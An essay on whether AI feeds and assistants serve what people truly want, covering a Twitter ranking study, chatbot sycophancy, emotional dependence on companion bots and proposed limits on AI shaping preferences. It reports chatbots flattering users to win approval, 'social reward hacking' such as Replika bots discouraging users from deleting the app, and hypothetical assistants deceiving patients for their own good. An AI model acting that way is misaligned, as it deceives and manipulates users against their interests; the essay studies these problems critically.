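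In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher than the tweets in the chronological list (by 0.06 standard deviations). They rated its political tweets lower than the chronological list's (by 0.18 standard deviations), and those tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

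The study doesn't establish that the algorithm exploits an impulse or that the survey answers reflect what people truly want, because it has no third measure to show which of the two signals is right. People who answer questions about tweets are probably more reflective than people who are scrolling, as Milli and colleagues suggest, but they may also be reluctant to admit that they enjoy an angry argument.

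Milli and colleagues then built an imaginary feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Impulse is therefore probably not the only source of political hostility. If it were, asking people what they wanted should have reduced both kinds.

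In an earlier study of Facebook, by contrast, ranking posts by stated preference showed people fewer posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may be more willing to endorse a bias against their political opponents than a bias against another race.

The researchers got a better result when they broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side. The tie-break never overrode a reader's ratings, but the preference for less hostility came from the researchers. The imaginary feeds also drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked. With more to choose from, people might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents.

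Researchers can also test whether people want an app by taking it away. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes a randomised study from before the 2018 American election, in which people who lost access to Facebook reported greater well-being, became less politically polarised and followed the news less. This is good evidence that Facebook was making some people less happy, but happiness isn't the only thing people use it for. Someone may want to follow an election even if the news makes her unhappy.

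### Why do chatbots flatter people?

Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), people reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when a correction threatens their identity or existing beliefs. Non-experts also judge answers by their length, fluency and confidence, so they may prefer polished legal advice to advice that a lawyer would accept. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic.

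Kazeev and Phan describe this as a gap between stated and revealed preference, since people say they value honesty and then reward dishonesty. Some of the gap has a simpler explanation. A person who prefers a confident but wrong answer about her lease usually doesn't know it is wrong. Like the man with the petrol, she is acting on a false belief, so her approval is not evidence that she wanted a wrong answer.

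Other people know what they are getting. A man who has written a poem for his wife's birthday may want a chatbot to praise it, even though he knows that the poem is mediocre and that the praise is flattery. If he also wants to become a better poet, he has two wants, and his approval of the chatbot's response shows only which one was stronger when he gave it.

We could ask people directly what they want from a chatbot. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted unpopular views.

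Those answers averaged about forty words, and people typically finished the survey of around twenty questions in thirteen minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat them as "top of mind" preferences, which recent news about AI may have influenced. They show what people say when asked once, and it would be a mistake to treat them as the true wants hidden behind people's clicks. Designers can still use a distinction people often made, between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. The poet, for example, could ask for honest criticism in general but admiration on his wife's birthday.

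Longer relationships with chatbots make the problem harder. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) discusses a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot character without meaning to. He chatted for hours without a break and wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked." Character AI, which hosts such characters, has reported receiving 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume.

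Kirk and colleagues call the danger *social reward hacking*. An AI uses social and emotional cues to get something its training rewards, such as a longer conversation or a higher rating, at the expense of the user's well-being over time. Training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it, but some cases are fairly blatant, such as when chatbots made by the company Replika tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

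But someone who is attached to a chatbot may truly want to talk to it. Some users say their AI companions relieve loneliness, and there is some evidence that companions have helped people who were thinking about suicide. Others report addiction, depression and anxiety. Even the blogger's account can be read in two ways, since he felt hijacked but also enjoyed the conversations more than those with almost anyone he knew.

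Kirk and colleagues propose *socioaffective alignment*, which means judging an AI by how the whole relationship affects its user over time, including how it changes what she wants. They base their standard on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships. An assistant might make some help harder to get so that the user keeps her own skills, or offer evidence about her health if she has asked for it.

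This standard favours wants that serve those needs in the long run. It is a standard for what is good for people, so a lonely man who prefers his chatbot to his neighbours may reject it without being wrong about what he wants. Kirk and colleagues present such conflicts between a person's present and future selves as a dilemma, and leave open how much weight each self should get.

### Should an assistant serve what we aspire to?

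Kazeev and Phan are less hesitant and want AI to serve the values people aspire to rather than the ones their behaviour reveals. They give the example of late-night video watching, a choice shaped by systems that profit from such choices. They think an AI should try to solve the user's actual problem, and developers would measure its success by results rather than ratings. It should also be accurate, honest and lawful, even when breaking these rules could please the user or get a better result.

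The rule about honesty is the most useful part of this for the woman on the sofa. An assistant that aims only at results might learn to deceive people for their own good. For example, it might make patients overconfident about a treatment because overconfident patients are more likely to keep taking it. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images" because sycophancy involves deceiving people to win their approval, while paternalism involves deceiving them to improve their lives. They would forbid both, so the assistant couldn't tell the woman that her twentieth video was a good use of the evening or lie that the battery was flat to get her to go to bed.

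People can accept this rule whether or not they believe in true wants, since it protects the woman from deception without ranking her wants. But an honest assistant still has to decide whether to load the next video. Kazeev and Phan say the user's goal determines which results count, and that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate trade-off between values. Her ideals support both of her goals, so designers who count only sleep as an aspiration have sided with what she wants at noon.

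AI companies have tried to write down what their assistants should do about such conflicts. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to consider both what a user immediately wants and the deeper goals behind the request. It accepts the kinds of reliance on AI that the user would endorse on reflection. In its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to flatter users.

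Instructions like these are better than maximising clicks, but they leave a lot to interpretation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises stating values in ordinary language without saying what a value is or how one relates to another. Suppose a developer tells an AI to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the ideas might do some of both. The AI can't tell from the word "helpful" which to choose. The phrase "on reflection" is similarly incomplete, because the woman reflected twice, on Saturday and on Tuesday, and reached opposite conclusions.

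Edelman and colleagues want to give values more structure. One method they recommend treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, as long as it isn't just a means to something else. In a study by Oliver Klingefjord and others, a chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. Some first said it should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. After reflecting, they talked about whether she could speak to trusted people with more life experience, and whether she could connect the choice to her own faith and conscience.

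The participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another in a particular situation. The researchers combined these judgements to find which values people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

An interview like this might help the woman stop describing her problem as a choice between sleep and scrolling, and say instead that she wants an hour to herself and enough rest to be patient with her sister. An assistant could then suggest the free hour at eight. But if she still wanted both the late hour and the sleep for their own sake, using the method would mean asking which want is wiser, and therefore ranking them.

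The method also favors wants that people can put into suitable words. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from addictions, fads and tastes before an AI acts on any of them. That seems sensible for a gambling urge caused by a drug. It is more worrying for a harmless pleasure that someone can't defend, such as watching videos of other people restoring old furniture, because a person can want to watch them without finding them meaningful.

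Edelman and colleagues recognise a risk of paternalism, since an assistant that tries to infer a user's "true" values without clear limits may project arbitrary interpretations onto her. They also point out that after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish what a user would have said herself from AI suggestions she simply accepted. They raise this as a problem for methods that rely on unstructured text, but a chatbot that interviews people about their values could have the same effect. The people who moved from the Bible to trusted mentors may have discovered what mattered to them, or they may have gone along with the interviewer. The 89% figure is evidence that people thought the process was fair, but they could have thought so in either case. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between moral assistance and subtle manipulation as an open question.

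Because preferences change and conflict, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, instead of searching for a person's preferences. This fits the peer view better than the other proposals, since people can agree on how an assistant should behave without knowing what a particular user truly wants. Most of us expect a human assistant to remind us of an early meeting, but few of us expect one to take our phone. Such standards would still have to leave room for unusual requests, since the woman may well want an assistant who takes her phone.

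### What if the system creates the want?

The discussion so far has taken people's wants as given, but Kanwal and Tran are more concerned that a system will change what people want. They imagine a feed designed for immediate enjoyment that shows someone more and more short, fast videos until she can no longer concentrate on anything long. Her viewing history would then show a strong preference for short videos. The feed's owners could cite it as proof that they were giving her what she wanted, and by then that might be true.

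The same thing can happen in the other direction. After an assistant spends a year dimming the woman's screen at eleven and congratulating her on every early night, she might care much more about sleep and feel grateful for the help. If her gratitude proves she truly wanted sleep all along, the first woman's enjoyment of short videos should prove she truly wanted those.

It is unclear how often AI systems create lasting wants. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed in their posts. But expressing a little more sadness for a while is different from wanting something new. Milli and colleagues cite Facebook and Instagram experiments of up to three months in which different ranking methods had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. Those experiments couldn't detect slower effects, such as writers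 learning to produce whatever the algorithm rewards. Personal chatbots may have more influence than feeds, because people tend to take advice from those they feel close to.

Kanwal and Tran build on a mathematical framework by Micah Carroll and colleagues, in which an AI can change a person's preferences. Carroll's team showed that common training methods favour preferences from different times. A system that learns by watching what people do favours the preferences they had before it influenced them. Training on approval favours their judgements after the interaction, and content feeds favour whatever engages them immediately.

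Carroll's team also considered a very cautious rule, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. This would prevent an AI from making someone want a result and then taking credit for it. But it would also prevent most useful help, since people could usually develop some preference that the help would frustrate. For the woman's assistant, it is also unclear what counts as doing nothing, because the next video loads unless something stops it.

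Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence what people want, and propose limits on how it may do so. The AI should not increase the conflict between a person's wants and her deeper commitments. It should leave her able to endorse the outcome later, and it should not add to her factual mistakes. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. They also limit how far the AI may change her preferences, using a gap that they define roughly as

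gap on day t = distance between her expected preferences on day t with the AI and on day t under a baseline

The gap must stay below a fixed size every day, and the sum of the daily gaps must stay below another limit.

Suppose we score the woman's preference for short videos over films from 0 to 100. If it would be 45 by December under the baseline and 80 with the feed, the gap is 35. A limit of 10 would rule that feed out, however much she had come to enjoy it. The formula caps only the size of the gap, so a sudden change could pass if it was small enough, even though Kanwal and Tran describe the daily limit as a limit on speed.

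The requirement of later endorsement is weak without this limit. Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the period, so the result for the woman's evening may depend on whether the period ends at midnight or at seven the next morning. And if a system has made her want what it provides over the course of a year, it has partly caused her endorsement at the end of that year.

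But someone has to choose the baseline. If it is the feed the woman already uses, an assistant that helped her enjoy novels again might change her more than the limit allows. If it is a life without any feed, much of her present liking for videos may count as the feed's influence. A similar difficulty arises on Twitter, where Milli and colleagues used the accounts people followed as evidence of their deliberate choices, but noted that the algorithm had influenced whom they followed. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is a poor choice for someone with an addiction, since it would leave the addiction in place.

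Limits on influence are attractive on the peer view because they don't require a true want. The requirement to avoid inner conflict is less neutral. Kanwal and Tran arrange preferences in layers, from momentary urges up to identity and values, and suggest that an AI help people bring their choices into line with the higher layers. In their example, a man works to support his family but works so much that he neglects them, so he should change his hours. Hardly anyone would disagree, because his work was a means of supporting them. The woman's free hour isn't a means in that way, and calling it a short-term want would rank it lowest before anyone had weighed it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits aren't the only correct ones, and that deciding which changes in a person count as improvements takes further value judgements.

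### Can she decide in advance?

An assistant can be accused of paternalism if it overrides what the user wants now, and of exploitation if it serves that want. Designers of all kinds give a similar answer, that the user should decide. She can tell the assistant what she wants, set limits on herself before temptation arrives, or undo what the assistant has done.

Asking her is the weakest of these, because her answer depends on when and how the assistant asks. Asking works better for the distinction people in the survey drew between defaults and requests. The woman could say that the feed should stop at eleven by default and continue if she asks. She would then have to make a small decision each night. She could still go on if she wanted to, but on nights when she had only lost track of time, the pause might be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly treat automatic playback and enforced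 breaks as ways of changing how often the impulsive part of a person decides alone.

Limits that people set on their own future behavior are better evidence of what they want than survey answers, because limits have consequences. In an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, people who could limit their future screen time used their phones less. This suggests that people would rather avoid some of their phone use, at least at the time they set the limit. But setting a limit is still a choice made at one moment, and some of the same people later resented their limits.

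A defender can reply that the assistant isn't being paternalistic if it only does what the woman told it to do. That is true, since it hasn't imposed anyone else's values on her. But it doesn't answer the peer view, because she has used the assistant at noon to override what she wants at eleven. Letting her bind herself at either time would make this fairer. At eleven, when she feels how badly she needs an hour to herself, she could reserve Thursday evening. The assistant would then refuse to fill it when she felt dutiful at noon on Wednesday.

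She could also choose a weaker form of binding, such as a lock that opens ten minutes after she asks. She might lose interest by then if she wanted the videos only because the phone was in her hand, but she would wait if she wanted an hour of freedom. The delay would distinguish some passing urges from lasting wants and leave the decision with her, though it wouldn't prove which want was true.

Keeping choices reversible limits the damage when the assistant guesses wrong. If it stops the feed on a night when she badly wanted it, she loses one evening of it, whereas a permanent lock could keep her from it for years. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI put more weight on preserving options as it becomes less sure what a person wants. But some losses can't be reversed. She can't get back the sleep she missed before a job interview, and a man can't easily undo a break-up that his chatbot encouraged.

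A person may also stop wanting to change a setting that is easy to change. Someone who has talked to a flattering chatbot every night for a year can delete it in seconds, but she may now find her friends tiresome by comparison. Kanwal and Tran therefore say that keeping options open has to include keeping the ability to form different beliefs and preferences. She could test her preference by going two weeks without the chatbot and then deciding whether to bring it back. Her decision would show what she prefers after time away from it, but not what she would have wanted if she had never used it.
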